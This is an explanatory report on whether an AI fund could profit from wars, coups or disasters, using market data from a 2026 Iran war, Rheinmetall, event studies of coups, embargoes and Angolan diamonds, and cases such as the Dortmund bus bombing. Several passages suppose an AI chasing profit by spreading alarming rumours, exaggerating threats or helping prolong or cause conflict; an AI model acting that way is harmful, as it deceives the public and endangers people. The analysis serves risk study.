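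Much besides the war affected share prices. Choe named strong profits as one of the main reasons that the S&P 500 was close to its record in September. Analysts expected third-quarter profits at the index's companies to be nearly 29% higher than a year earlier, which would be the third straight quarter of growth above 25%. NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) attributed both the year's big gains and the slide that followed to AI companies. By 20 November, the slide had taken the index more than 10% below its record of 6 October.

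On 1 December, oil rose by nearly 5% after the new attacks on ships, but the S&P 500 gained 0.81% because AI shares were recovering, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The index stood at 7,401 the next day, roughly 8% above its level at the start of the year. Choe (2026) reported in *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* that AI shares fell sharply on 4 December and wiped out the week's gains.

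The record highs therefore do not show that the war helped US shares, because nobody can observe how shares would have done without it. By 9 September the S&P 500 had gained about 12% since the start of the year. Profits and enthusiasm for AI might have raised it by 18% while the war lowered it by 5% (1.18 × 0.95 ≈ 1.12). Or they might have raised it by 8% while the war added a little under 4%, which gives the same 12% gain.

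Daily price movements suggest that the war held share prices down. Shares fell when the ceasefire collapsed in July. They reached a record on 4 August, and CBS News' *Dow soars 900 points on strong corporate earnings* listed hopes of a deal with Iran among the reasons. Another record followed three days later, after weak jobs data made an interest rate rise less likely. The Straits Times' *S&P closes at record high as soft jobs report eases rate-hike concerns* (2026) reported that peace talks had also eased oil prices and fears of inflation. When Brent passed $100 on 9 September, energy was the only S&P 500 sector to rise. Reporters' explanations of a single day's trading are partly guesswork, but these reports consistently treat escalation as bad for the index and progress towards peace as good.

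An AI managing an S&P 500 fund would have had trouble finding the war's effect among the much larger effects of company profits and AI companies' shares. An AI that bought oil before the war and sold it in early December would have earned a return of about a third, before costs.

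## Whether defence companies' shares gain from war

US defence shares, the investment in Musk's scenario, did worse than the overall market during the 2026 war on Iran, while the price of oil rose by about a third. Defence shares tend to rise when investors begin to expect a war or a larger military budget, but they do so much less reliably once the fighting has started.

### From a war to a shareholder's return

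A war helps a missile maker's shareholders only if, among other things, governments order more missiles than investors expected. Governments may instead use up the missiles they already own and put off replacing them, or pay for new ones by cancelling other weapons. *US defense stocks see no Iran war lift after early surge* (Agarwal, Singh and Cherian, 2026) reports analyst Richard Safran's view that conflicts divert money from developing new weapons to immediate operations.

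The company then has to make the missiles. If its factories are already busy, it needs new production lines, trained workers and scarce parts, which can take years and cost a great deal before any customer pays. It also needs a good margin, the part of each sale left after costs. Under a cost-plus contract, profit grows with costs, but under a fixed-price contract, a wartime rise in the price of steel or labour reduces the company's profit. The government may then tax the profit heavily or press the company not to pay it out to shareholders.

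Even a company that passes all these tests can be a bad investment if its shares were too expensive to begin with. A share price is the product of two numbers:

> share price = expected profit per share × price investors pay for each dollar of that profit

At the start of April 2026, US aerospace and defence shares cost about 32 times the profit that analysts expected over the next 12 months, compared with about 20 times for the S&P 500. At 32 times, a share with an expected profit of $10 costs $320. If investors paid only 20 times, the price would fall to $200, and expected profit would have to rise by 60%, to $16 a share, to keep the price at $320.

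### Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026

The NYSE Arca Defense index, which covers 34 US companies, gained about 12% in February 2022, the month Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2026, the first full month of the war on Iran, it fell by nearly 8%, while the S&P 500 fell by 5%. European defence shares fell by 11% in their worst month since the pandemic, as investors who feared an energy shock sold shares of all kinds.

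Strategists told Agarwal and colleagues that investors were selling defence shares after large gains, not because they expected governments to spend less on defence. The United States had spent weeks building up its forces in the Middle East, and defence shares had risen along with gold and oil. David Bianco of the asset manager DWS said share prices already included a lot of "conflict premium", and he had begun selling some of his defence shares before the bombing started.

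Others doubted that the war would bring much new money. President Trump had already asked for a military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, up from the $901 billion approved for 2026. Douglas Harned of Bernstein, a research firm, saw no sign that the war would push spending above that request, so he expected no gain for the shares. Sameer Samana of Wells Fargo thought profit forecasts would rise only if the war lasted longer or spread.

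The companies were also short of capacity. The Pentagon wanted more missiles and ammunition, but increasing production takes a long time. Analysts had expected profits at five of the largest contractors to grow by about 15% in 2026. By the end of March, a month into the war, they expected only 12%. The Trump administration was also pressing the companies to put production ahead of payments to shareholders.

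The contrast looks sharper than it is because the two months cover different parts of a crisis. Russia invaded on 24 February, so the February 2022 figure includes more than three weeks of rising tension and only three trading days of war. The Iran war began at the end of February 2026, so the March figure leaves out the weeks when investors were buying in anticipation. Comparing the build-ups to the two wars would be fairer, and defence shares rose in both.

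### The trade on real prices

Musk's imaginary AI buys defence shares and bets against companies that sell to consumers. The S&P 500 can stand in for the consumer companies in a rough test of this trade. It fell by 3.14% in February 2022, according to S&P Global. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Defense Stocks Sank as Democrats Took Congress* that the S&P 500's aerospace and defence companies were down nearly 1% for the year by 4 November 2026. The S&P 500 was up about 8% for the year in early December.

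| $100 million on each side | February 2022 | March 2026 | Most of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence shares | +12% | −8% | −1% |
| S&P 500 | −3% | −5% | +8% |
| Gain or loss on defence shares | +$12m | −$8m | −$1m |
| Gain or loss on the short position | +$3m | +$5m | −$8m |
| **Total** | **+$15m** | **−$3m** | **−$9m** |

The last column is approximate, because its two returns end a month apart and its defence figure comes from a different index. Consumer shares may also have done better or worse than the whole market. But the trade would have lost money in February 2022 only if consumer shares had risen by more than 12%, and would have made money in March 2026 only if they had fallen by more than 8%.

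In the earlier war, holding shares for longer could earn far more. Shares in the German arms maker Rheinmetall more than doubled in price in the 11 months after the invasion of Ukraine. A fund that had bought them and shorted consumer shares would have made money unless consumer shares had also doubled. But the fund would have had to choose the right company, and Rheinmetall is an obvious choice only in hindsight.

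One month's returns are very weak evidence of whether defence shares gain from war, because whole industries often rise or fall by several percent in a month for unrelated reasons. Two wars are also too few to establish a typical result. They do show that buying defence shares can make a lot of money in a few weeks, as in February 2022, and can fail even when a large war breaks out, as in March 2026.

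### Rheinmetall's rise and fall

Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, makes ammunition and armoured vehicles. The table's prices for February and March 2022 come from Rheinmetall's own share history. Those from September 2022 to May 2025 come from UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers*, which lists the share price on each day the bank changed its advice. The later prices are based on *Rheinmetall-Aktie verliert 58 % vom Rekordhoch* (2026), which put the shares at about €850 on 5 November 2026, 58% below their record, implying a record of just over €2,000.

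| Date | Share price | Compared with 25 February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2022 | €101.20 | |
| 28 March 2022 | Above €200 | 2 times |
| 15 September 2022 | €144.70 | 1.4 times |
| 20 January 2023 | €224.00 | 2.2 times |
| 12 November 2024 | €574.00 | 5.7 times |
| 28 May 2025 | €1,898.00 | 19 times |
| 3 October 2025 (record) | Just over €2,000 | 20 times |
| 5 November 2026 | About €850 | 8 times |

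The share price did not simply follow the fighting. By September 2022, less than seven months into the war, it had fallen by more than a quarter from its March level. It rose fastest between November 2024 and May 2025, more than tripling while European governments were planning to rearm. Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that the EU was planning an €800 billion boost to defence spending and that Rheinmetall's chief market was entering a massive military build-up.

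Rheinmetall kept growing while its shares fell. Its *Financial figures* (2026) reported that sales rose by 29% in 2025 and operating profit by 33%, but investors had hoped for more. Net profit fell to €696 million, when analysts had expected €1.15 billion, according to Invezz's *Rheinmetall falls on earnings miss but Ukraine, Iran wars boost sales outlook* (2026). Katanich's *Rheinmetall expects 45% growth and defence pivot yet shares still fall* (2026) reported that the shares fell on the day the company forecast sales growth of 40% to 45% for 2026.

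In the first half of 2026, operating profit rose by 74%, but Rheinmetall (2026) also reported an operating free cash flow of minus €1.6 billion, which means that far more cash left the business than came in. Then one order after another went wrong:

- In August, Germany cancelled a delayed programme to build frigates, the F126, and Rheinmetall cut its sales forecast for the year, as Murray and Inverardi (2026), in *Rheinmetall scales down 2026 sales outlook on scrapped frigate program*, reported.
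- The same month, the chief executive, Armin Papperger, described a €12.4 billion order for Boxer armoured vehicles as effectively certain and expected Germany's decision by the end of the year, according to Murray.
- In November, Rheinmetall confirmed that Germany could not place the Boxer order before 2027. The company also blamed late acceptance of artillery ammunition, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 183 · Rheinmetall cuts 2026 forecast to EUR 13.2 billion* (2026). Its shares fell by more than 17% in early trading the next day (Euronews' *Rheinmetall shares plunge 17% after profit warning over order delays* (2026) gives the figure).

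Rheinmetall's new sales forecast of €13.2 billion was still about a third above its 2025 sales. trend's *Rheinmetall senkt Prognose für 2026 erneut* (2026) reported that operating profit rose 62% in the third quarter. A week later, the arms maker CSG lowered its margin targets and its shares fell by more than 20%, which pulled Rheinmetall's shares down too, according to *CSG crasht, Rheinmetall fällt* (2026). MOZ's *Warum ist die Rheinmetall-Aktie gefallen?* adds that investors had begun to doubt whether they could rely on Rheinmetall's plans at all.

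On 27 November, Rheinmetall cut its sales target for 2030 from about €45 billion to between €33 billion and €37 billion. trend's *Rheinmetall senkt Mittelfristziele deutlich* (2026) reported that analysts had already expected only €36.8 billion. The shares rose by about 3% that day but stayed below €800, according to *Rheinmetall-Aktie +3%* (2026).

An investor who bought the shares the day after the invasion still had almost eight times their money at the end of November 2026, while one who bought at the record high had lost more than 60%. The later buyer was right that Europe would spend much more on weapons, but had paid a price based on a faster increase than the one that came.

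### Returns around wars and over decades

Researchers usually judge how an event affects a share by its abnormal return, the part of the price change that general market movements do not explain:

> abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement that day

Suppose a defence share normally moves in line with the market. If the market falls by 2% on the day a war breaks out and the share gains 1%, its abnormal return is 3%. An investor who owns the share and shorts an equal value of the broad index earns roughly 3%.

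By this measure, defence shares usually gain from news of war and lose from news of peace. In *War And Peace*, Shapiro, Switzer and Mastroianni found this pattern for a portfolio of defence contractors. In the Gulf War, companies that spent heavily on research and faced few competitors had the largest abnormal returns, perhaps because governments could not easily buy from anyone else.

Ciccone and Kaen (2016), in *The financial performance of aircraft manufacturers during world war II*, found the same reactions in the shares of US aircraft makers. The shares had positive abnormal returns when governments built up their forces or fighting broke out, and negative ones when the war seemed close to ending. The companies became more profitable during the war, but this did not bring shareholders higher returns. They would have done better to sell after Pearl Harbor and buy the whole market. By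 then, share prices seem to have already reflected the wartime boom.

During the Korean War, aircraft makers' shares beat the market and rose on news that the war would continue. But their returns were not unusually high after accounting for company size, how expensive the shares were and whether they had recently been rising.

Over the whole Cold War, large US contractors were excellent investments. Someone who held them from 1948 to 1989 ended up with about 2.4 times as much as someone who held the whole market, including dividends. That works out at about 14.8% a year, compared with 12.4%. Nearly all of the advantage after 1970 came in a single decade:

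| Average yearly return, including dividends | 50 largest contractors at the start of the decade | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 12.6% | 7.3% |
| 1980s | 17.9% | 17.7% |

These returns do not simply track military spending. The United States left Vietnam and cut its military budget in the early 1970s, then spent heavily on rearmament in the first half of the 1980s, yet contractors' shares did no better relative to the market in the 1980s than in the 1970s. This may be because investors undervalued the shares after Vietnam and then bid them up at the end of the 1970s, before most of the new orders arrived.

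Extra risk doesn't clearly explain the gap either. From 1970 to 1989, the contractors' returns rose and fell about a quarter more than the market's, but that difference could be due to chance.

Most of the contractors also had large civilian businesses. Among 39 of the contractors, returns tended to be highest, at about 20% a year, when defence contracts were worth around 43% of sales. For a company as specialized as the aircraft maker Grumman, whose defence contracts were worth 87% of sales, the same pattern predicts a return of about 12%, slightly less than the S&P 500's. The pattern is weak and appears only when one company with extreme results is left out, but it does not support the idea that the companies most dependent on defence have the highest returns.

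High profits for a company are weak evidence of high returns for its shareholders. On most measures, US defence contractors have earned more than similar companies in the same industries, especially since 1992, possibly because mergers left fewer competitors. But shares in a very profitable company usually cost more to buy, because their price already reflects the profits investors expect.

### Governments that took the gains back

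In both world wars, governments taxed away much of the extra profit that companies made. They used excess-profits taxes, which apply to profits above a baseline, usually what the company earned before the war or a fixed return on its capital. Suppose a company made $10 million a year before the war and makes $30 million a year during it. An 80% tax on the extra $20 million takes $16 million and leaves the company with $14 million. Its profits have risen by 40% instead of 200%, before any other taxes.

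Britain introduced an excess profits tax in 1915 at 50% and had raised it to 80% by 1917, when the United States adopted its own. In the Second World War, Britain's rate reached 100% and the American rate 95%, although both governments promised to refund a small part after the war. From 1942, US officials could also reopen military contracts and recover profits they considered excessive.

These taxes covered companies in general, so a maker of tinned food with a wartime boom had to pay them, just as a maker of tanks did. They also seriously weakened the incentive to avoid waste, because at a rate of 95% a company kept only five cents of each dollar it saved in costs.

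The United States taxed excess profits again during the Korean War, at 30%, but has not done so for any war since. A fund can probably ignore the risk of such a tax if it expects a small war, but not if it expects a world war, because a government that is conscripting its citizens comes under strong pressure to limit shareholders' profits from the war.

Public anger can also last long after a war. By the 1930s, many Americans believed that bankers and arms makers had drawn their country into the First World War for money. In 1934, the US Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, to investigate the arms industry. The committee held 93 hearings over about 18 months and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and Pierre du Pont, whose family company had sold enormous amounts of explosives.

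The Nye Committee documented large wartime profits, bribes to foreign officials and companies that worked together to keep prices high. It found little evidence that arms makers had conspired to bring about the war. The committee recovered no money, but its members called for steep wartime taxes, and a majority wanted the government to own arms factories. Congress did not go that far. The hearings helped build support for the Neutrality Acts, the first of which, in 1935, banned arms sales to countries at war. Arms makers therefore lost customers in later wars, at least until Congress relaxed the ban in 1939.

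Unlike an expected penalty, an excess-profits tax applies whether or not anyone discovers that an agent chose to start a war. In the payoff test, the tax reduces the rise in defence shares. An 80% tax might not cut that rise by 80%, since investors also care about the years after the war, but it would make the trade much less attractive.

### Fighting, fear and budgets

Military budgets seem to matter more to defence shareholders than the fighting. On 4 November 2026, with the war on Iran unresolved, the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections made Trump's $1.5 trillion budget look much less likely. Lockheed Martin's shares fell by 6.9% that day and L3Harris's by 6.5%, while the S&P 500 rose by 1.6%, according to Ehsan. Lockheed's fell even though it had a record $292 billion of orders waiting. Analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, still expected a budget of about $1.15 trillion,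 over a quarter more than the $901 billion already approved, but the shares fell because investors had hoped for more.

Rheinmetall's shares rose fastest in months when countries that were not at war decided to spend more on weapons for many years. A lasting threat gives a company time to build factories and sell what they produce. A short war may use up ammunition, but it can end before a new production line opens, leaving a company that has just doubled its capacity to find other customers.

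The effect of war on defence companies' shares is hard to separate completely from the effect of rearmament, because wars create much of the fear that leads governments to rearm. Europe would probably not have planned such large defence budgets if Russia had not invaded Ukraine. Shareholders may gain most from a frightening war nearby that leaves the company's factories and customers untouched. The war also has to come as a surprise, or the shares will already be expensive.

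An AI that owned defence shares and cared only about their value would therefore have more reason to keep governments afraid than to start a war. It could exaggerate a rival country's strength, spread alarming rumours or lobby for a larger defence budget. These methods take fewer resources than provoking a war and are less likely to be punished. In most democracies, the lobbying would also be legal.

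## Companies that gain from a particular conflict or coup

A war can raise a company's profits even if demand for its products doesn't rise. Suppose ten companies equally share a market worth $1 billion a year, taking $100 million each. If a war shrinks the market to $600 million a year but drives out six of the companies, the remaining four take $150 million each. Those four are better off even though the country is much poorer.

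Disorder can help a company in other ways. A government that urgently needs money for weapons may sell mining rights cheaply. A coup may bring in rulers who return property that the previous government seized. A war that blocks one country's exports raises the price producers elsewhere can charge.

### Angola's diamond companies

Jonas Savimbi, leader of the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, died in an ambush on 22 February 2002. A ceasefire six weeks later ended the long civil war. In *Diamonds Are Forever, Wars Are Not*, Guidolin and La Ferrara (2007) used his death to test whether investors thought the war had been good or bad for diamond companies. His death suited this test because it was sudden and left little doubt about who had won.

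Angola's civil war seemed likely to hurt diamond companies. The country's oil came from offshore platforms, far from the fighting, but its diamonds lay mostly in river deposits inland. The rebel group UNITA fought to control those areas and sold diamonds to buy weapons.

The researchers formed a portfolio of the seven companies that operated in Angola and were listed on major international exchanges. Their control portfolio held similar diamond companies with no mining rights there. If investors had expected peace to help companies in Angola, the Angolan portfolio should have done better than the control.

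The portfolio of diamond companies with assets in Angola had an abnormal return of −4% on the day Savimbi died. The cumulative fall reached 7% over the next three days, according to Duarte, who summarized the study for the Harvard Kennedy School. The control portfolio did not react, so general news about the diamond trade can't explain the fall. Companies with a larger share of their assets in Angola lost more.

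*Diamonds Are Forever, Wars Are Not* offers three explanations:

- The war kept new competitors out.
- Both sides needed cash quickly, so companies could bargain for cheap mining rights. UNITA's terms became especially generous after UN sanctions made it illegal to deal with the rebels. A former miner recalled foreign dealers paying just $250 for the right to prospect.
- Wartime secrecy made it easier to strike profitable unofficial deals.

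Each of these explanations predicts that shares would fall when the war ended, so the fall alone doesn't show which of them are right. Duarte adds that the companies' shares also fell when the government tightened regulation, which suggests that investors feared a stronger government. But the shares rose after anti-corruption episodes during the war. This is hard to reconcile with the third explanation, because those episodes should have hurt a company that relied on secret deals.

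Events after the war also fit the bargaining explanation. *Diamond Industry* (2017), a review of the Angolan trade, reports that revenue from diamond sales rose from $638 million in 2002 to $1.2 billion in 2006, while the government's income from diamonds rose from $45 million to $165 million. The government's share doubled, from about 7% to 14%. The revenue left for everyone else still grew by about three quarters, so peace was good for the industry as a whole. Investors in the seven companies seem to have expected most of the benefit to go to others.

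The study is small, covering seven companies and one main event. The war also protected these companies only partly from the government, which had created a state-controlled monopoly on buying diamonds and suspended existing mining contracts two years before Savimbi died.

### Secret decisions to overthrow governments

During the Cold War, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to overthrow several governments that had nationalized foreign companies' property. When a coup succeeded, the companies got their property back. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) examined whether the companies' share prices rose when officials secretly approved plans for these coups.

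The study included operations that had declassified planning documents and affected at least one publicly traded company. Five countries qualified. The documents gave the dates of 22 secret events, mostly approvals by a head of government or an intelligence chief, or grants of at least $1 million. Seventeen made a coup more likely or advanced it, and five cancelled or scaled back a plan.

A company that had lost a tenth of its property should gain much less from a coup than one that had lost everything. The researchers therefore scaled each company's reaction by the value of its seized property relative to that of its shares. The results below cover the four days starting with each event, with the sign reversed for cancellations.

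| Target | Company | Seized property, relative to the value of its shares | Gain if the company had lost everything | Gain for the actual company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1953 | Anglo-Iranian Oil | 31% | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| Guatemala, 1954 | United Fruit | 15% | 16.5% | 2.4% |
| Congo, 1960–61 | Union Minière | 34% | 22.7% | 7.6% |
| Cuba, 1960–62 | 11 companies | 1% to 95% | No clear gain | No clear gain |
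| Chile, 1970–73 | 6 companies | 3% to 67% | No clear gain | No clear gain |

Across all five countries, a company that had lost everything would have gained 9.4% in four days and 13.4% in sixteen. The average company in the sample had lost much less, so it gained only about 1.6% in four days.

These decisions were top secret, so they should not have affected share prices until the public learned of them. Prices reacted anyway, which strongly suggests that somebody leaked the plans. Prices did not trend upward in the 20 days before a decision but rose gradually afterwards, as they would if the news spread from a few people to many. When officials cancelled or scaled back a plan, shares in a company that had lost everything would have fallen by an estimated 11.7% in four days.

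The researchers also checked whether public news could have caused the rise. They dropped every day on which the *New York Times* had mentioned both the country and its leader, and the estimated gain grew to 12.5%. When they shifted the event dates by up to 40 days in either direction, the effect disappeared.

Cuba is an exception that may support the leak explanation. The American plan to invade was so widely known that President Kennedy reportedly said Fidel Castro didn't need spies because he could read the newspaper. Investors would therefore have learned little from a leak that the plan had been secretly approved. They may also have expected the invasion to fail.

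In the four countries where the coup succeeded, about three quarters of the total gain came from the secret decisions and the rest from the coup itself. Someone who learned of a plan early could therefore have made most of the profit and sold before the coup began.

Some of the companies were close to the people planning the coups. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA from 1953, had been on United Fruit's board. Kermit Roosevelt, a CIA agent, alleged that Anglo-Iranian Oil had proposed the first plan for the coup in Iran. The American company ITT offered the CIA $1 million to overthrow Salvador Allende's government in Chile.

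ITT's offer makes sense under the payoff test. Dube and colleagues valued its seized Chilean property at $107 million. If the payment had raised the chance of recovering it by just one percentage point, the expected gain would have covered the cost, ignoring any penalty. A company can have a strong incentive to support a coup even when the effect on its share price is small. ITT's Chilean property was only about 4% of the company's value, so shareholders might hardly have noticed its return.

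The study does not identify who traded on the leaks. It also cannot establish whether companies' profits determined American policy, because the US government had its own strong ideological and strategic reasons to remove these governments.

### Arms makers and embargoes

When the United Nations bans arms sales to a country at war, law-abiding arms makers lose that market until the ban ends. More fighting should lower their share prices, because it makes the ban likely to last longer. A company secretly breaking the ban should gain, since demand rises while most of its competitors stay away.

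In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009) used this difference to look for illegal sales. They studied 153 companies and eight countries under UN embargoes between 1990 and 2005, including Angola, Liberia, Sudan and Yugoslavia. They chose 18 sudden events that clearly increased or reduced the fighting, then measured the companies' abnormal stock returns over the three days around each event.

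The researchers had no direct data on which companies broke the law, so they divided the companies by how corrupt experts considered their home countries. A company in a more corrupt country is probably less likely to be punished for illegal sales.

| Home country of the arms maker | 8 events that increased fighting | 10 events that reduced fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Less corrupt | −0.54% | +0.32% |
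| More corrupt | +1.06% | −0.49% |

The two groups reacted in opposite directions to the same events. Companies from more corrupt countries moved in the predicted direction in 13 of the 18 events, so the pattern was not due to one unusual war. The effect was stronger for small companies, for which sales in a single war would matter more.

The researchers examined 33 events outside embargoes and found no difference between the two groups of arms makers. This is evidence against innocent explanations for why fighting might help some of them more than others. Some might specialize in the cheap weapons used in civil wars, for example, or sell legally to nervous neighbouring countries, but those advantages should also appear when no embargo is in force.

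This evidence is still indirect, because share prices reflect what investors believed, and the investors may have been wrong. A company might also have sold weapons to a middleman who broke the embargo. The researchers found 23 cases in which a company's shares repeatedly reacted to a war as if the company were selling weapons there illegally. Companies from less corrupt countries, which made up most of the sample, accounted for 14 of these cases.

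The results suggest that whether a company gains from more fighting can depend on the expected penalty for breaking an arms embargo. An embargo gives an arms maker a financial reason to want peace if punishment is likely, but otherwise it protects the company from competition and makes the war more profitable.

DellaVigna and La Ferrara estimated that a typical company in a more corrupt country earned only about $1.7 million a year from illegal sales to one country under embargo, assuming that each event changed demand for weapons by 40%.

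### Oil companies in the 2026 war on Iran

The war on Iran blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and raised the price of oil for producers everywhere. Brent crude spent much of the spring above $100 a barrel, with a peak of $126, as Bussewitz (2026), in *Major oil companies reap massive profits*, reported. The companies' results for April to June, the second quarter, were among their best in years:

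| Company | Second-quarter profit | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | $32.7 billion | +44% |
| ExxonMobil | $14.5 billion | +105% |
| Chevron | $12.1 billion | +385% |
| Shell | $10.8 billion | +200% |
| BP | $3.9 billion | +141% |

The figures for ExxonMobil and Chevron come from Bussewitz, and Aramco's from Associated Press' *Big oil companies continue to post banner profits* (2026). Those for Shell and BP come from 徐's *全球石油巨头因美伊战事大赚一笔* (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Caijing*. All are based on the companies' own results.

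Aramco gained even though the war disrupted its exports. Its output was about 11% lower than a year earlier, 徐 reports, but Brent's average price in the quarter was almost 50% above its February level. A producer that sells 11% fewer barrels at a price 50% higher gets about a third more revenue. At that price, it would have to lose a third of its sales before its revenue fell below the original level.

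Despite its profit, Aramco had $12.3 billion left from the quarter after investment, well short of the $21.9 billion it owed in regular dividends. ExxonMobil and Chevron were better placed because they produce much of their oil in the United States and could sell it at the higher price without sending it through the strait.

Chevron also cut costs and set a record for American production, so the war was not the only reason for the higher profits. Even a large profit can disappoint shareholders. ExxonMobil's profit was its highest in four years but still missed analysts' forecasts, according to Offshore Engineer's *ExxonMobil Misses Forecasts Despite Four-Year Profit High* (2026).

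Companies that buy a lot of fuel did badly. AllMind's *Who are the economic winners and losers of the US-Israel war*, a summary of an Al Jazeera story, gives an industry estimate that airlines in the Middle East would lose $4.3 billion after making a profit of $7.2 billion in 2025, a drop of $11.5 billion. By contrast, ExxonMobil and Chevron together earned about $17 billion more in the second quarter than a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the airline estimate appears to cover a whole year and those airlines also faced a war in their own region. Air New Zealand, which is far from the fighting, warned of a loss of about $200 million.

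Many of the losses do not appear in any company's accounts. Fuel shortages in several countries, for example, were externalities for an oil company's shareholders. Bussewitz reported sporadic rationing in Australia and closures of government offices in Nepal and Sri Lanka.

Governments may take back some of the profit. Democrats in Congress proposed a tax on large oil producers' profits in March, and in August President Trump complained that ExxonMobil and Chevron had made "too much money" and said they should return some of it to the public. Peace would also reduce the profit. Associated Press reported that US crude fell 5.4% on 4 August after the Treasury secretary said a deal to reopen the strait might be only a day away.

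### Gaining from a conflict and causing it

An oil company can make billions from a war that it did nothing to start. ExxonMobil and Chevron profited from the war with Iran, but the United States and Israel launched the attack, and neither company sets the price of oil. Anyone with an S&P 500 index fund owned a little of both companies and shared in their profits, whether or not they supported the war. A rise in a company's share price does not show that it caused a conflict. An investigator would need evidence of what the company did and of whether events would have gone differently if it had not done so.

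Companies can also prolong a war they did not start. UNITA sold diamonds to pay for weapons, so its customers helped prolong the fighting, although the share-price study does not show that the seven listed companies were among them. An arms maker that breaks an embargo contributes more directly. ITT went furthest by offering to pay for a coup, but its offer does not prove that the money would have made a difference.

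For the payoff test, these studies provide evidence on the price changes and, for embargoes, on the effect of likely punishment. They do not estimate what it would cost an outsider to cause such an event, or how often the attempt would fail. A fund with $100 million in the Angolan portfolio would have lost about $7 million in the days after Savimbi's death. Keeping the war going would have avoided that loss, but $7 million is little money with which to influence a civil war, and the fund could have avoided the same loss by selling its shares.

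The fund could also have profited from peace by shorting the same seven companies. A $100 million short position would have gained about $7 million when the war ended, so an AI that pursued only profit could have had a financial reason to help end the war.

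## Bets that pay when something breaks

Some contracts pay far more than shorting the diamond companies would have. They can return ten or thirty times their cost when something goes wrong, so even a person with little money can have a strong financial interest in a disaster.

### What $1,000 can buy

Put options are the most familiar of these contracts. Suppose a share costs $50, and a put that lets its holder sell the share for $45 costs 50 cents. If the share falls to $30, the holder can buy it for $30 and sell it for $45, so the put is worth $15, thirty times its cost. If the share stays above $45 until the option expires, the put is worth nothing.

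A credit default swap is a contract that works like insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults (fails to pay what it owes). Cover on $10 million of debt might cost 2% a year, or $200,000. If the borrower defaults and lenders recover only 40% of their money, the seller pays the missing $6 million.

An event contract usually pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The Saddam Security, whose price tracked the chance of war, was an early example. People now trade such contracts on prediction markets like Polymarket, one of the largest.

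| | What $1,000 buys | If the harm happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short position | A bet against 20 shares at $50 | Share falls to $30: gain of $400 | Loss if the share rises, with no upper limit |
| Put option | 2,000 puts at 50 cents | Share falls to $30: payout of $30,000 | Loss of $1,000 |
| Credit default swap | A year's cover on $50,000 of debt | Default with 40% recovered: payout of $30,000 | Loss of $1,000 |
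| Event contract | 10,000 contracts at 10 cents | Payout of $10,000 | Loss of $1,000 |

Real credit default swaps usually cover millions of dollars, but the proportions are the same.

The large payouts partly reflect long odds. A contract that pays thirty times its cost is a fair bet if the chance of a payout is one in thirty. But if the buyer can raise that chance to one in two, $1,000 of puts has an expected payout of $15,000. If the attempt fails, the buyer loses only the stake, apart from any punishment.

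Every contract needs a seller, who gains if nothing goes wrong. The seller has as much money at stake as the buyer but often has less power over the outcome, because one person may be able to cause a disaster, while anyone hoping to prevent it must first find out about the plan. The need for a seller also limits how much a buyer can win, since a very large order raises the price and attracts attention.

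Unlike the other bets, an event contract pays if the event happens, however investors react to it. Someone who buys puts before an attack needs share prices to fall afterwards, but prices may rise instead, as they did when war broke out in 1991 and 2003.

### The attack on the Borussia Dortmund bus

On 11 April 2017, a man bombed the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a German football club with shares on the stock exchange. He had bought put options on those shares the same day. The attack injured the defender Marc Bartra and a police officer, as DW reported.

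The bomber, whom German authorities identified only as Sergei W., admitted the attack but said he wanted to make money and not to hurt anyone, according to Reuters' *Borussia Dortmund bus bomber gets 14-year prison sentence*. Prosecutors said he had hoped to gain half a million euros from options worth about €26,000, according to Firstpost's *German man responsible for shrapnel bomb attack on Borussia Dortmund bus sentenced*. That gain would have been about 19 times his stake. UATV gives the stake as €44,000, in which case the gain would have been about 11 times the stake.

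The club's shares rose after the attack, UATV reports, so the bet failed. Prosecutors thought the price could have dropped significantly if the bomb had killed or seriously injured players. So the options would have paid more if the attack had done more harm. A football club is a much easier target for this kind of bet than a broad index, because a few players account for much of its value.

He left letters suggesting that Islamists were responsible, but police arrested him ten days later. To profit, he had to buy the options before the attack, and the purchase left a dated record of his motive. In November 2018, a court found him guilty of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018). Prosecutors had asked for life.

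Ignoring punishment, the plan needed only a 5% chance of success to break even at the lower stake. The prospect of prison should have made it a terrible bet for almost anyone, but some people misjudge their chances of getting caught.

### Suspicious trading before attacks

Other claims involve traders who supposedly knew an attack was coming. They might be the attackers, their friends or people who overheard something. The evidence for these claims is much weaker than in the Dortmund case.

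The best-known claim concerns the attacks of 11 September 2001, when terrorists hijacked American Airlines and United Airlines planes. The day before, traders exchanged 4,516 puts on American's shares but only 748 calls, which gain value when a share rises. Snopes describes this 6-to-1 ratio, and a 12-to-1 ratio for United a few days earlier, as far from the roughly equal numbers normally expected.

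Raw option-trading ratios mean little without a record of how often they occur. In *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001*, Poteshman (2006) built such a record from past trading. He concluded that put buying before the attacks was unusually high, which is consistent with some buyers having known about them in advance.

The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, found innocent explanations for the trades. A single US institutional investor with no conceivable ties to al-Qaeda had bought 95% of the United Airlines puts traded on 6 September, as part of a strategy that also included buying American Airlines shares. A newsletter had recommended many of the American Airlines trades to its subscribers the day before.

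These findings are compatible, because Poteshman measured how rare the trading was, while the Commission could find out who had traded and why. Rare trading is also less suspicious than it sounds, because a level of put buying seen on one trading day in a hundred will occur two or three times a year in any one company's options, and almost every day in some company's. The Commission's evidence is therefore the better guide to whether the terrorists or their associates profited.

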